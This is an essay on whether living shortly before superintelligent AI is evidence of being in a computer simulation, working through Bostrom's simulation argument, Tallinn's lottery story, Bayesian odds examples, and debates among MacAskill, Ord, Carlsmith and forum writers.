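# The approach of transformative AI as evidence that we are simulated

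## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that people who live shortly before the creation of superintelligent AI have a special reason to suspect that they live in a computer simulation. Jaan Tallinn (2012), an Estonian programmer and investor who had launched Skype, led up to the idea with a story about a lottery in *Why Now?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit. He got the story from Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality. In it, someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten should simply be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10⁶⁰ should assume that they have misunderstood the rules.

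Tallinn was troubled by how unlikely it seemed that he should live when he did. He had come to think that computers able to design better computers might soon set off a runaway growth of intelligence, which would end with most of the matter in the universe doing computation. On what he called extremely conservative estimates, the era after that event would last at least a trillion trillion times longer than the era before it. Being alive in the last decades before the change, perhaps even as one of the programmers who decide how it goes, looks like a win at absurd odds. Tallinn kept his view of the coming event but suspected that he was wrong about the universe, which might contain a great many such decades, most of them simulated inside computers.

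This puzzle led to the claim that superintelligent AIs would have reasons to simulate the years just before the creation of such AIs more than other times. If they do, most people in those years are in simulations, and people today who think that superintelligent AI is near should suspect that they are too. Some writers go further and treat our odd position in time as evidence that the simulations exist.

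In any history that includes transformative AI, somebody has to live just before it arrives, just as somebody holds the winning ticket in most lotteries. This is a good objection to treating our position as evidence that we are simulated if every explanation makes that position equally rare, but it is weaker if one of them makes it common. A lottery winner who hears that the organisers may have printed the same number on every ticket has some reason to think they did, though how much depends on how likely such a misprint was to begin with.

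### Superintelligence and the AI transition

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. The AI transition is the period in which a civilisation goes from having no superintelligence to being shaped by one. It could go well or very badly, and much of the worry is about misaligned AI, which is AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers.

An original history is one that happens physically rather than in a computer, and its inhabitants are original people. The simulators are whoever runs a simulation, whether a civilisation or a single superintelligence. A transition simulation simulates a civilisation, including conscious people, in the years before it builds superintelligence. The definition specifies conscious people because a superintelligence could instead study the twenty-first century with statistical models that contain no experience,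 and such models would not add to the number of people who wonder whether they are in a simulation.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our level survive to technological maturity, which he calls the "posthuman" stage; almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of their own past; or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. The number of simulated histories per original history, R, is the share of civilisations that reach maturity, times the share of those that want to run such simulations, times the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The share of people who live in simulations is then R / (R + 1). If only one civilisation in a thousand matures, only one in a hundred of those is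 interested, and each interested one runs ten million simulations, then R is 100 and 99% of people live in simulations. When interested civilisations run that many simulations, R can be small only if one of the two shares is almost zero.

Numbers like ten million are small by Bostrom's estimates. He calculated that simulating every human mind that has ever lived would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could run the whole simulation in one second with a millionth of its capacity. The argument also assumes that a computer which reproduces the workings of a brain in enough detail would have experiences. Bostrom took this as given, so his argument gives people who reject that assumption no reason to think they are simulated.

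Getting from "most people like us live in simulations" to "we probably do" takes one more principle. If nothing in our experience distinguishes simulated people from original ones, our confidence that we live in a simulation should match the share of people who do. Bostrom illustrates this with a harmless stretch of DNA that a known percentage of people carry without any outward sign. Someone who has never had a DNA test should put the chance of carrying it at that percentage. This reasoning does not settle which of the three alternatives holds. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among them, and in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he still gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" rather than an exact figure.

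This argument does not yet yield the claim about the AI transition. Its simulations, which Bostrom calls ancestor-simulations, cover all of human history, so they multiply the number of people in every period by the same factor. A Roman farmer and a programmer in 2026 are equally likely to be living in one. A large number of these simulations would make it less surprising to live before superintelligence, because they would add to the number of people who do, relative to the immense population of the future. But our generation would still make up the same share of the people living before superintelligence as it did in the original history. To explain why someone would live at the very end of that period, the simulations have to concentrate on the end.

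A modest preference for simulating the transition would be enough to place most simulated people in it. Bostrom considered selective simulations of a single person's life and noted that there would have to be about 100 billion of them for every ancestor-simulation before most simulated people were in them, because about 100 billion humans have lived. A transition simulation with eight billion inhabitants holds about a twelfth as many people as the whole of history, so thirteen for each complete simulation would be enough to hold most simulated people. At a thousand to one, nearly 99% of simulated people would live just before superintelligence. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether someone would want to simulate these years in particular.

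### Counting people and moments

Tallinn explained the counting with a traffic jam, an example borrowed from another of Bostrom's papers. Slow lanes hold more cars than fast ones, and each driver also spends longer in them. If every driver kept a photograph of each moment on the road, most of the photographs would show the slow lane. Each photograph stands for an observer-moment, a short stretch of one person's experience, which some writers count instead of whole lives. Moments are much easier to count than lives in a transition simulation, which might run for only twenty years and start its adults off with memories of a childhood that nobody lived through.

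The lottery puzzle also depends heavily on the reference class, the set of observers from which one reasons as if one had been drawn at random. If the class includes every mind that will ever exist, our early position is astonishing, but if it includes only people who see superintelligence approaching, our position involves no luck, since everyone in the class shares it. Bostrom is cautious about whom to include. In the FAQ he writes that he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether one can be indifferent among observer-moments that differ greatly from one another.

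Two rules for this kind of reasoning dominate the debate. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in one's reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to how many observers in exactly one's own situation it contains. The two rules can lead to sharply different conclusions about what our place in time is evidence for.

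Bostrom's own argument needs neither of them in full strength. He contrasts his principle, which applies only where we have no information about which group we belong to, with the premise of the Doomsday argument, which he calls much stronger and more controversial. That premise has us reason as if we were random samples from everyone who will ever live, even though we know which century we are in. The Doomsday argument uses it to infer from our early place in history that humanity may not last long. The claim about the AI transition can rest on either principle. If someone has independent grounds to believe that transition simulations are plentiful, Bostrom's principle is enough to make people in our position suspect that they are in one. Arguing in the other direction, from our surprising position to the existence of the simulations, takes something closer to the Doomsday premise. Tallinn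 uses his lottery to argue in that direction, so his argument is controversial for the same reason.

An infinite universe is a problem for both. If there are infinitely many original people and infinitely many simulated ones, one can pair them off and say that neither group is larger. Tallinn raised this as the weak point of his own reasoning. He answered from experience that people lose lotteries far more often than they win them, so frequencies must mean something even in an infinite world. Bostrom's FAQ proposes a way to define such frequencies exactly. The method takes the fraction of observations of a given kind within a sphere centered on the computer running our simulation, and uses the limit of that fraction, as the sphere grows without end, in place of a ratio.

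### Cooperation without contact

Several of the proposed motives for running transition simulations involve acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose two superintelligences are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One has only dry land but wants there to be whales somewhere in the universe, and the other has only ocean but wants there to be forests. Each understands the other well enough to work out how it decides. The one with land plants forests because it predicts that the other will keep whales only for a partner who plants forests. The one with ocean keeps whales for the corresponding reason, so both get what they want.

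A related idea is correlated choice, in which two agents choose alike because they use the same or similar reasoning, though neither causes the other's decision. The clearest case is a person and an exact simulation of that person. If one decides to change careers after an hour's thought, so does the other, and neither can tell which of the two they are.

### How near the transition looks in December 2026

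The argument applies to people alive now only if superintelligence is fairly close. If it were ten thousand years away, the present would be an ordinary period of history, and simulators interested in the transition to superintelligence would have little reason to start their simulations in our time.

Developers now report that AI does much of the work of AI research. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday, although people still set the priorities. OpenAI published a second post with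 the same title (2026) on November 18. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail at three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

The AI developer Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR unusual access to its research. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra's summary of the conclusions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation by AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace continues. Largely because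 of METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI will outperform human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts the measurements but not the forecast, because METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and going from there to mastery of every other field may require data that AI research cannot supply. For the simulation puzzle, it hardly matters whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or, for example, 2045, since both are close to the present on Tallinn's scale. A permanent halt short of superintelligence would matter a great deal, because then no one would be living before the transition.

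### Three separate questions

Talk about simulations tends to mix up whether we live in one, who would run it and why, and whether the answers should change what anyone does. Bostrom's argument requires mature civilisations to run many simulations, but their reasons can be anything. The claim about the AI transition depends on a motive, because simulators would have no other reason to pick out these years. Doubts about the motive are therefore also doubts about whether we live in such a simulation. Tallinn's hypothesis was that superintelligences search through simulated histories to find one another, and he expected others to improve on it.

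In the FAQ, Bostrom advises people who think they are probably living in a simulation to do, to a first approximation, what they should do anyway, such as brushing their teeth and being kind to people and animals. He makes a partial exception for creating superintelligence, where he thinks it plausible that the possibility of being simulated affects how people should proceed. Tallinn gave two reasons to carry on as if the world were physical. First, simulators presumably care about their results, so what simulated people do can affect the world outside. Second, some of our copies may be original people, whose choices match ours and have consequences that nobody supervises. He illustrated the second reason with a comparison he credited to Michael Vassar. A man who believes he is Napoleon, and knows that most people who believe this are in mental institutions, should still behave as Napoleon,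 because if he is right his actions matter enormously.

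## Calculating what living just before advanced AI is evidence for

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it would be more likely with the hypothesis true than with it false. Here the observation is that we live just before superintelligence, and the hypothesis is that we live in a simulation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is easiest to apply to odds:

odds of being simulated, for someone at the transition = prior odds of being simulated × (chance of living at the transition if simulated ÷ chance of living there if original)

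The prior odds are the odds a person would give before learning when they live. The ratio in brackets is called the Bayes factor. If it is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds, however improbable the observation was.

### A worked example

Suppose that an original history contains 10¹⁶ people over all time. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) reaches this number in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* by assuming that Earth stays habitable for about a billion years and has a billion people in each century. Suppose also that 8 billion of the 10¹⁶ people live at the transition, and that someone runs simulations containing 10¹² people in total, half of whom live at the transition.

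There is then one simulated person for every 10,000 original people, so someone who did not know when they lived should put their chance of being simulated at about 0.01%. A simulated person has a one in two chance of living at the transition, and an original person has a one in 1.25 million chance. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a Bayes factor of 625,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 10,000 gives odds of 62.5 to 1 that someone living at the transition is simulated, or a probability of about 98%.

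Counting the people who live at the transition gives the same answer faster. There are 500 billion simulated people and 8 billion original ones, so the simulated share is 500/508, or about 98%. The two methods always agree, because multiplying a group's size by the share of its members who live at the transition gives the number who live there.

If the simulators spread simulated people over history in the same way as the original people, only 800,000 simulated people would live at the transition, alongside 8 billion original people, so someone living then would still have a 0.01% chance of being simulated. Living at the transition would be as rare as before, but it would not be evidence for or against being simulated.

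Making the period rarer does not strengthen the case either. If the original history were a thousand times longer, the Bayes factor would be a thousand times larger, but the prior odds would be a thousand times smaller, so the posterior odds would still be 62.5 to 1. The length of the future matters only if it affects the number of simulations. It might, since a larger civilisation could run more of them.

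| People in the original history | Simulated people in total | Share of simulated people at the transition | Simulated people at the transition | Chance that someone at the transition is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹² | 50% | 500 billion | 98% |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹² | 0.00008%, as in the original history | 800,000 | 0.01% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10¹² | 50% | 500 billion | 98% |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹² | 0.8% | 8 billion | 50% |
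| 10¹⁶ | 10⁹ | 50% | 500 million | 6% |

The evidence for simulation therefore comes from the concentration of simulated people at the transition. Even odds require only 0.8% of simulated people to live then, because that share is 10,000 times the share in the original history, which is just enough to cancel prior odds of 1 to 10,000. The last row shows that concentration is not sufficient if the simulations hold too few people in total.

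All of these rows assume that the simulations exist. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) applied the odds formula to whether anyone runs simulations at all. He started with even odds and took as his evidence that humanity has not yet made such simulations. This is almost as likely with simulators as without them, because most simulated civilisations would not have made any either. The chance that we are simulated therefore stays just below 50%, however many simulations the simulators would run. The 50% comes from his starting odds, but whatever the starting odds, a large number of simulations in one possible world does not make that world the actual one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas points out that, for the same reason, Bostrom's roughly even split among his three alternatives is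 compatible with a two-thirds chance that we are original. Whether living at the transition should itself raise our confidence that simulators exist depends on the rule we use for reasoning about our own existence.

### Seeming to live at the most influential time

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill asked whether people who care about the very long-run future should spend their charitable money now or leave it for someone to spend later. The most influential time, as he uses the term, is roughly the time when that money would do the most good, so they should spend it now if that time is now. If an AI built this century will settle the goals that govern the rest of history, this century is probably the most influential time.

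He doubted that it does, partly because seeming to live at such a time should make us suspect that we are in a simulation. Our descendants would probably study the most influential period far more than other periods, just as historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. He concluded that someone who seems to live in that period is much more likely to be in a simulation than not. He added that quite a few people had thought of this argument independently.

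The comparison with historians supports a large Bayes factor, but MacAskill's conclusion is about the final odds, which also depend on the prior odds. With a factor of 625,000 and prior odds of one to a billion, the chance of being simulated would still be under one in a thousand.

MacAskill was also reluctant to put much weight on simulations because bad reasoning would be a more ordinary explanation for why people think they live at the most influential time. Present events are easier to notice than future ones, and people have often overrated the dangers of new technologies, including trains and bicycles. Elsewhere in the post, he supposed that someone who does not live at the most influential time has about a 1% chance of seeing strong-looking evidence that they do. He considered this conservative, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed to people at the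 time.

The possibility of error greatly weakens the case that we are simulated. If half of all simulated people and 1% of original people see evidence that advanced AI is near, the Bayes factor is 50. With the example's prior odds, the chance of being simulated is then only about 0.5%. The prior chance would have to be about 2% for simulation to be as good an explanation as error.

The factor drops from 625,000 to 50 because the observation has become vaguer. Many original people have believed that they lived at a turning point, but few have lived in the last years before superintelligence. Someone in 2026 can distinguish their situation from that of a preacher in the Reformation, and they should use the more specific description if they trust it. They have better grounds to trust it than MacAskill had in 2019, now that AI does much of the work of AI research at leading developers. But they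 could still be wrong. If AI progress stalled at this point for a thousand years, with ten billion people in each century, about 100 billion original people, rather than 8 billion, would see what we see, and the 98% in the example would fall to 83%.

### Disputes about the prior

How surprising it would be to live at the most influential time depends on the prior chance of doing so. In the post, MacAskill put that chance at one in a million, because he expected about a million more centuries, or at one in 100,000 if only the first tenth of them are candidates. In the paper, he counts people instead. If 100 trillion people are still to come, one's prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor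 of about 3. He thinks that informal arguments about AI cannot be millions of times stronger evidence than that.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to this prior in the comments on MacAskill's post. Events such as extinction, or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can prevent later events of the same kind, so they are more likely to come early than late. Ord suggested starting from Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of roughly one in 2,000 for the coming century. Ord preferred to measure time in human lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance becomes about 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred variant of the rule.

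MacAskill replied that, by the same rule, the first human should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one later. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. Neither persuaded the other, and in his paper MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He thinks the reasons to expect early people to have more influence should enter as evidence rather than as part of the prior.

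Another commenter pointed out that Ord's prior leaves a different coincidence unexplained, because living so early in a very long history is itself improbable. The commenter saw three possible explanations: we are extremely lucky, we are not early (because we are in a simulation or the future is short), or early people have less influence than they think. Ord agreed that his prior makes a long future unlikely, and that it gives us only a one in a million chance of being in the first millionth of all people. So our position is still surprising on his prior in a world like the one in the example, where the 100 billion people so far are the first hundred-thousandth of the total.

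Similar disagreements come up in *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, an exchange on the same forum. One participant found it striking that simply being early is stronger evidence that we live at the most influential time than the familiar arguments about when advanced AI will arrive. Another participant replied that the details of those arguments matter more, and that Doomsday arguments that don't involve simulations mostly cancel out.

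The choice of prior doesn't affect the head count in the example. If 500 billion simulated people and 8 billion original people live at the transition, the odds of being simulated are 62.5 to 1, whether or not an original person should be surprised to live there. The prior matters to someone who, like Tallinn, infers from the surprise that there are simulations. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous and criticises both of the arguments in MacAskill's paper, but the head count doesn't depend on the idea of influence. It only requires simulators to take a special interest in the transition, even if the people in it have no better opportunities to do good than anyone else.

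### Is every observation improbable?

Beforehand, a medieval shepherd was as unlikely to be exactly that shepherd as a programmer is to be alive in 2026. If improbability were reason enough to suspect a simulation, everyone should suspect one.

MacAskill answers this with an analogy to a pack of cards. Any particular order of 52 shuffled cards has a chance of about one in 10⁶⁸, but dealing an ordinary-looking jumble gives no reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled. Dealing every suit in perfect sequence does, because an unshuffled pack would quite likely be in that order.

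This answer can be abused. After dealing a jumbled sequence, someone could propose that a trickster had arranged the pack in exactly that order. The proposal predicts the cards perfectly, but the deal is no evidence for a trickster, because before it there were about 10⁶⁸ equally good proposals of the same kind, and each deserved only a tiny prior probability. The hypothesis that simulators concentrate on the AI transition would have the same flaw if we had picked the transition only because we live in it.

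Suppose that the simulators in the example divide their 10¹² simulated people equally among a thousand favourite periods. The transition then has a billion simulated people and 8 billion original ones, and the chance that someone in that period is simulated falls from 98% to 11%. So the argument requires a reason to simulate the transition that would convince someone who lived at another time.

### Would a simulation contain your bookshelf?

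Another objection is that people observe much more than the approach of superintelligence. You may, for example, see certain books on a shelf. Simulators in the far future, working from incomplete records, would almost certainly get the books wrong. On our ordinary picture, we live in the original history and any simulations come later, so no simulated person sees exactly what you see. You could then conclude from the shelf that you are original. Replacing "living at the transition" with "seeing exactly this" in the odds formula makes the chance of that observation zero for simulated people.

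In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this problem seriously but thinks a good version of the simulation argument survives it. He distinguishes two types of argument. A Type 1 argument treats certain scientific claims as established, chiefly about how much computing power advanced civilisations would have, and reasons from them to Bostrom's three alternatives. He reads Bostrom's original paper as a Type 1 argument.

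Carlsmith discusses two objections to Type 1 arguments. The first is that they are selectively sceptical. Bostrom's simulations save computing power by leaving out the inside of the Earth and representing distant stars only roughly, so anyone who knows that the stars are real has strong evidence of not being simulated. We are at least as sure of the stars as we are of how fast a planet-sized computer could run, so it is hard to see why we should rely on the belief about computers and set aside the one about stars. The second objection is that the arguments undermine themselves. If we are simulated, our physics describes the world inside the simulation, and we may be able to learn little from it about the simulators' computers.

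A Type 2 argument makes no claim about computers. It concerns only what to believe if most people with experiences broadly like ours are simulated, and it has two steps:

- As in Bostrom's DNA example, if you knew only which group you belonged to, the simulated share of that group should be your chance of being simulated.
- The rest of your evidence should not change this chance.

Carlsmith illustrates the steps with ten people who wake up in identical white rooms. Nine are simulated and one is not, and each has a different number from 1 to 10 on their hand, assigned at random. Someone who sees a 3 is the only person who sees it, but should still be 90% confident of being simulated, because the unsimulated person was no more likely to get a 3 than anyone else. If only the unsimulated person could have gotten a 3, someone who saw a 3 would know they were not simulated.

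In the Type 2 argument, the books are like the random numbers. We came to believe that no simulation contains them by first placing ourselves in the original history and then adding the simulations. Someone who had not yet seen the shelf would have no more reason to expect those books in the original history than in a simulation. Any one person, simulated or original, is extremely unlikely to see exactly those books, so the two probabilities roughly cancel in the odds formula.

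If simulators concentrate on the transition, living at that time is evidence of being simulated. In the example, 0.01% of all people are simulated, but learning that one lives at the transition raises the chance of being simulated to 98%. The second step therefore fails when applied to all people. It works when applied only to people at the transition, unless another trait, such as having a job in AI, is also more common in simulations.

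The Type 2 argument limits what a person can consistently believe about simulations, though it does not show that they exist. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is like the example can give only about a 0.16% chance to being an original person living at the transition in such a world. More simulations make the limit stricter. In Carlsmith's own example, there are 999,999 simulated people for each original one, so someone who gives that situation a 20% chance can give at most a one in five million chance to being an original person in it.

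### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith thinks the Type 2 argument has real force, but he does not know how far it extends. It seems to apply even if all the simulated people are squid-like creatures who believe that they live early in their own civilisation's history. Humans can see that they have hands rather than tentacles, but if a world in which humans simulate squids is about as plausible as one in which another species simulates humans, having hands is no better evidence that they are not simulated than having certain books. If this is right, transition simulations would not have to copy human history to count towards the argument. Carlsmith also leaves open how the reasoning works in an infinite world.

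He is also unsure how people should adjust the rest of their beliefs. Suppose you start out certain that you are original, and think there is a 1% chance that someone will one day create a million simulated people for each original person in your position. The Type 2 argument requires you to think it a million times more likely that you are a simulated person in such a world than an original person in it. If you also still think that such a world has a 1% chance of existing if you are original, you end up more than 99.9% confident that you are simulated. Thomas argues along these lines that we should be almost certain that we are in a simulation.

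Carlsmith replies that we can avoid this conclusion by replacing the 1% with a much lower probability that we are original people with a great many simulations in our future. But to remain 90% confident that we are original, we would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that, if we are, no one will ever create simulated people on that scale. Nobody has enough evidence about the distant future to be that certain.

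## Whether working on AI adds evidence of being simulated

Some of the few people who work on transformative AI think their work gives them more reason than other people have to suspect that they are simulated. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that a person who is not simulated is very unlikely to be involved in AI, while a person who is simulated is quite likely to be. Anyone involved in AI who accepts both premises should become much more confident that they are simulated. The post describes the idea as rushed and very speculative.

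The author supports the first premise by asking readers to imagine being a soul that will wake up at random in one of at least 100 billion bodies, the number of humans who have lived so far. The soul knows that these beings will one day create a superintelligence that colonises the universe, and that nothing else they do will matter nearly as much. It then wakes up as one of the first 1,000 people who try to influence that event, which had a chance of about one in 100 million.

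Most of that improbability comes from doing this work, not from living in this period. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses how to estimate the chance that a momentous event falls within one's own lifetime. If the event is equally likely to happen in any human life, the relevant figure is the share of all humans so far who are alive today, which is about 7%. For the arrival of superintelligence, he thinks it is better to count technological and economic advances than people. Even if we count people, someone equally likely to be any human born so far has about a one in 14 chance of being alive today. Given that, the chance of being one of 1,000 particular people among the eight billion alive is one in eight million. Including the people of a very long future would make living now improbable too, but it would not change the one in eight million.

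The second premise has much less support. The author has an intuition that a superintelligence would have many reasons to simulate the people involved in its creation, but admits that this part of the argument is shaky. The author thinks the more important motive would be to find out what other AIs exist. A commenter on another post, *are we so good to simulate*, guessed with very little confidence that perhaps half of the simulations run for science or trade would be of civilisations roughly in our position, where superintelligence is fairly close and their decisions apparently affect how it goes. That guess is about the position of a whole civilisation, so it does not cover how many of the simulated people would work on AI.

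### People who have applied the argument to themselves

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has said something similar about himself. His tweet came up in the comments on *Our Reality*, a post proposing that a misaligned superintelligence is simulating us to learn what rivals it may meet in space. Miles had written that if we are being simulated, most simulations of him would be of this kind, but he called the idea "a big pile of speculation that I don't take very seriously". He was then asked why he didn't, given how odd it was that he had the personality of one of the few people so worried about AI. Miles answered that the idea needs a great many assumptions and that he distrusts reasoning from one's own existence. He also expected a useful simulation to have the same physics as the outside world, in which case he would act much the same whether or not he was in one.

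Alexander seems to take the idea more seriously. According to the AI researcher Simon Lermen, who criticised the idea in 2026, Alexander puts a high probability on our living in a simulation related to the current situation in AI, and thinks the only argument against this is that it is too weird. One of Lermen's readers applied Alexander's reasoning to himself, arguing that he is far more connected to the arrival of superintelligence than almost anyone in history and that this is evidence he is simulated.

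*Our Reality* extends the argument to its readers. If superintelligence matters as much as they believe, it is strange that they have the traits that drew them to a community long obsessed with it. In a world full of simulations of the transition, a large share of conscious people might have those traits. According to the post, Sam Altman and Elon Musk should believe its thesis much less than other readers. People who play historical video games choose to be kings more often than peasants, so an obscure researcher is probably not the main character of a simulation run for entertainment. Altman and Musk can't rule that out so easily. Their prominence makes the purpose of the simulation harder to guess, but it doesn't make them less likely to be simulated.

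### Leaving most people out

In the earlier example, 8 billion original people and 500 billion simulated people live at the transition, so the odds that any one of them is simulated are 62.5 to 1. Suppose 10,000 of the original people work on AI.

If every simulation contains the whole population, the 500 billion simulated people make up 62.5 copies of the world, with 625,000 AI workers among them. An AI worker's odds of being simulated are then 625,000 to 10,000, which is again 62.5 to 1, the same as a dentist's. Working on AI is extremely unusual, but it is equally unusual among simulated and unsimulated people, so it adds no evidence of being simulated beyond that from living in the period.

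Now suppose that a tenth of the simulated people at the transition work on AI. That makes 50 billion simulated AI workers and still only 10,000 original ones, so an AI worker's odds of being simulated rise to 5 million to 1. Working on AI multiplies the odds by 80,000 because it is 80,000 times as common among simulated people as among original ones. This fits the view of a commenter on *Our Reality*, who estimated that working on AI adds several orders of magnitude to the coincidence of being alive now.

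| Share of simulated people at the transition who work on AI | Odds that an AI worker is simulated | Odds that anyone else at the transition is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000125%, as in the original history | 62.5 to 1 | 62.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 5 million to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 50 million to 1 | 1 to 160 |

The last column assumes that the other simulated people are a random mix of everyone who does not work on AI. The odds that someone outside AI is simulated fall as the AI workers' odds rise, because the total number of simulated people is fixed. In the last row, the dentist has less than a 1% chance of being simulated.

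For AI workers to make up 10% of conscious people, simulators have to leave most other people out or represent them without making them conscious. A simulation could contain the 10,000 AI workers and 90,000 other conscious people, with simple models standing in for the remaining billions. Simulators might do this to save computing power. If they could simulate 500 billion conscious people in total, they could run only 62 complete simulations but 5 million selective ones, which would be a far better sample for learning how often various kinds of AI arise. *Our Reality* likewise argues that most of human history is probably fake and that many apparent people may not be conscious. One commenter added that an AI could run many times more simulations if it simulated only the key decision-makers in full.

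Selective simulation also makes the argument less dependent on enormous numbers. Complete simulations must contain 8 billion people at the transition to give someone living then even odds of being simulated, but 10,000 simulated AI workers are enough to give an AI worker even odds. One of the less generous cases considered earlier had only 500 million simulated people at the transition, which gave everyone there a 6% chance of being simulated. If a tenth of those simulated people work on AI, an AI worker's odds of being simulated are 5,000 to 1. These odds for AI workers depend on simulators choosing people in this way.

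### Running the important thoughts more often

*Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* goes further, arguing that simulators would choose which moments to simulate as well as which people. Simulators who want to use their computers efficiently would run a thought more often the more it affects the final AI. That favours the thoughts of those who got involved first, since they could still change the course of events. The author expects researchers who make AI more capable to interest simulators less, because their work has less effect on what the final AI is like.

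A commenter on *Our Reality* explained how such a method might work, using the example of a program that tests a poker strategy. The program could start with 100,000 deals and play each of them 100 times. In many deals the player folds every time, so playing them again would reveal almost nothing. The program therefore picks the 10,000 deals with the most variable results and plays each of those another 1,000 times. This tenth of the deals then makes up 55% of all the play. The program can repeat the selection at later points in the hand.

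Simulators who treated history in this way would return repeatedly to points where a small difference could lead to a different AI. These aren't always the most important points. If a laboratory director would make the same crucial decision in every run, simulators would learn little from repeating it. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that people who reliably steer the world towards one predictable outcome would be simulated less.

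Counting moments rather than people strengthens the first premise only slightly for someone who already works on AI. Someone who works 2,000 of their 5,800 waking hours a year spends about a third of their waking moments at work, so finding oneself in such a moment is about three times as unusual as having the job. The job itself was already rare, since only one in 800,000 of the original people at the transition had it.

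By the same reasoning, an AI worker's time away from work would be evidence against being simulated. If simulators ran only thoughts that could affect the final AI, an AI worker who noticed they were cooking dinner could conclude that they were original rather than simulated at that moment, whatever they remembered about the morning. Their odds of being simulated would rise when they sat down to work and fall when they stopped. Simulators could avoid this pattern by running whole days or years, but they would then have to use much of their computing power on activities that couldn't affect the final AI.

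### Everyone is special in some respect

The author was most confused about whether our position is really so unlikely, since everyone is exceptional in some way by chance. This is the earlier objection that every observation is improbable. A commenter illustrated it with his own name, arguing that the probability that his name is Alex, given that it is Alex, is one, so there is nothing to explain.

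The author replied that a soul looking down on the world before it was assigned a body would notice the people who are going to influence the most consequential event in history, but would not notice Alex because of his name. This is nearly right, but a trait that stands out is evidence of being simulated only if simulators have an independent reason to favour it. The same is true of the transition itself. The tallest person in the world would stand out too, yet great height is no evidence of being simulated unless simulators prefer to simulate tall people. Simulators may have a reason to favour people who influence the first superintelligence, if they want to know how superintelligences turn out.

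The commenter's better point was that a person who worships Zeus also thinks their own beliefs are special. People in many fields expect to influence the most consequential event in history, and someone who wants to change the world will almost always think they can take part in it. An AI worker may therefore be observing only that their work seems to them to be the most important there is.

Suppose that all AI workers and 1% of everyone else, simulated or original, have the impression that their work will help decide the future. About 80 million original people and 54.5 billion simulated people then have it, so the odds that someone with the impression is simulated are about 680 to 1. The impression therefore multiplies the starting odds of 62.5 to 1 by only 11, instead of 80,000. This applies MacAskill's worry about error to a job instead of a century. An AI worker can use the higher figure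 only if they are confident that AI will decide the future, rather than some other cause with equally devoted followers. The commenter was unsure whether the objection defeats the argument, and thought that being close to the people who work on AI might outweigh it.

### Curiosity as a common cause

Lermen argues that the people who find the argument persuasive are not a random sample of those who live near the transition. Intelligence and curiosity lead them to read Alexander's blog and enjoy thought experiments about their own existence. The same traits lead people to found AI companies or research AI safety, so it is no great coincidence that someone who wonders about simulations also works on AI. A commenter on *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* had similarly remarked that people interested in AI have almost always heard of the simulation argument.

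This is a good answer to anyone who treats their interest in simulations as a second coincidence on top of their job in AI, but it doesn't address the first coincidence, which is the job itself. Similarly, guests at a dinner for lottery winners shouldn't be surprised that the person next to them has won, but they can still ask whether the lottery they won was as hard to win as they had thought.

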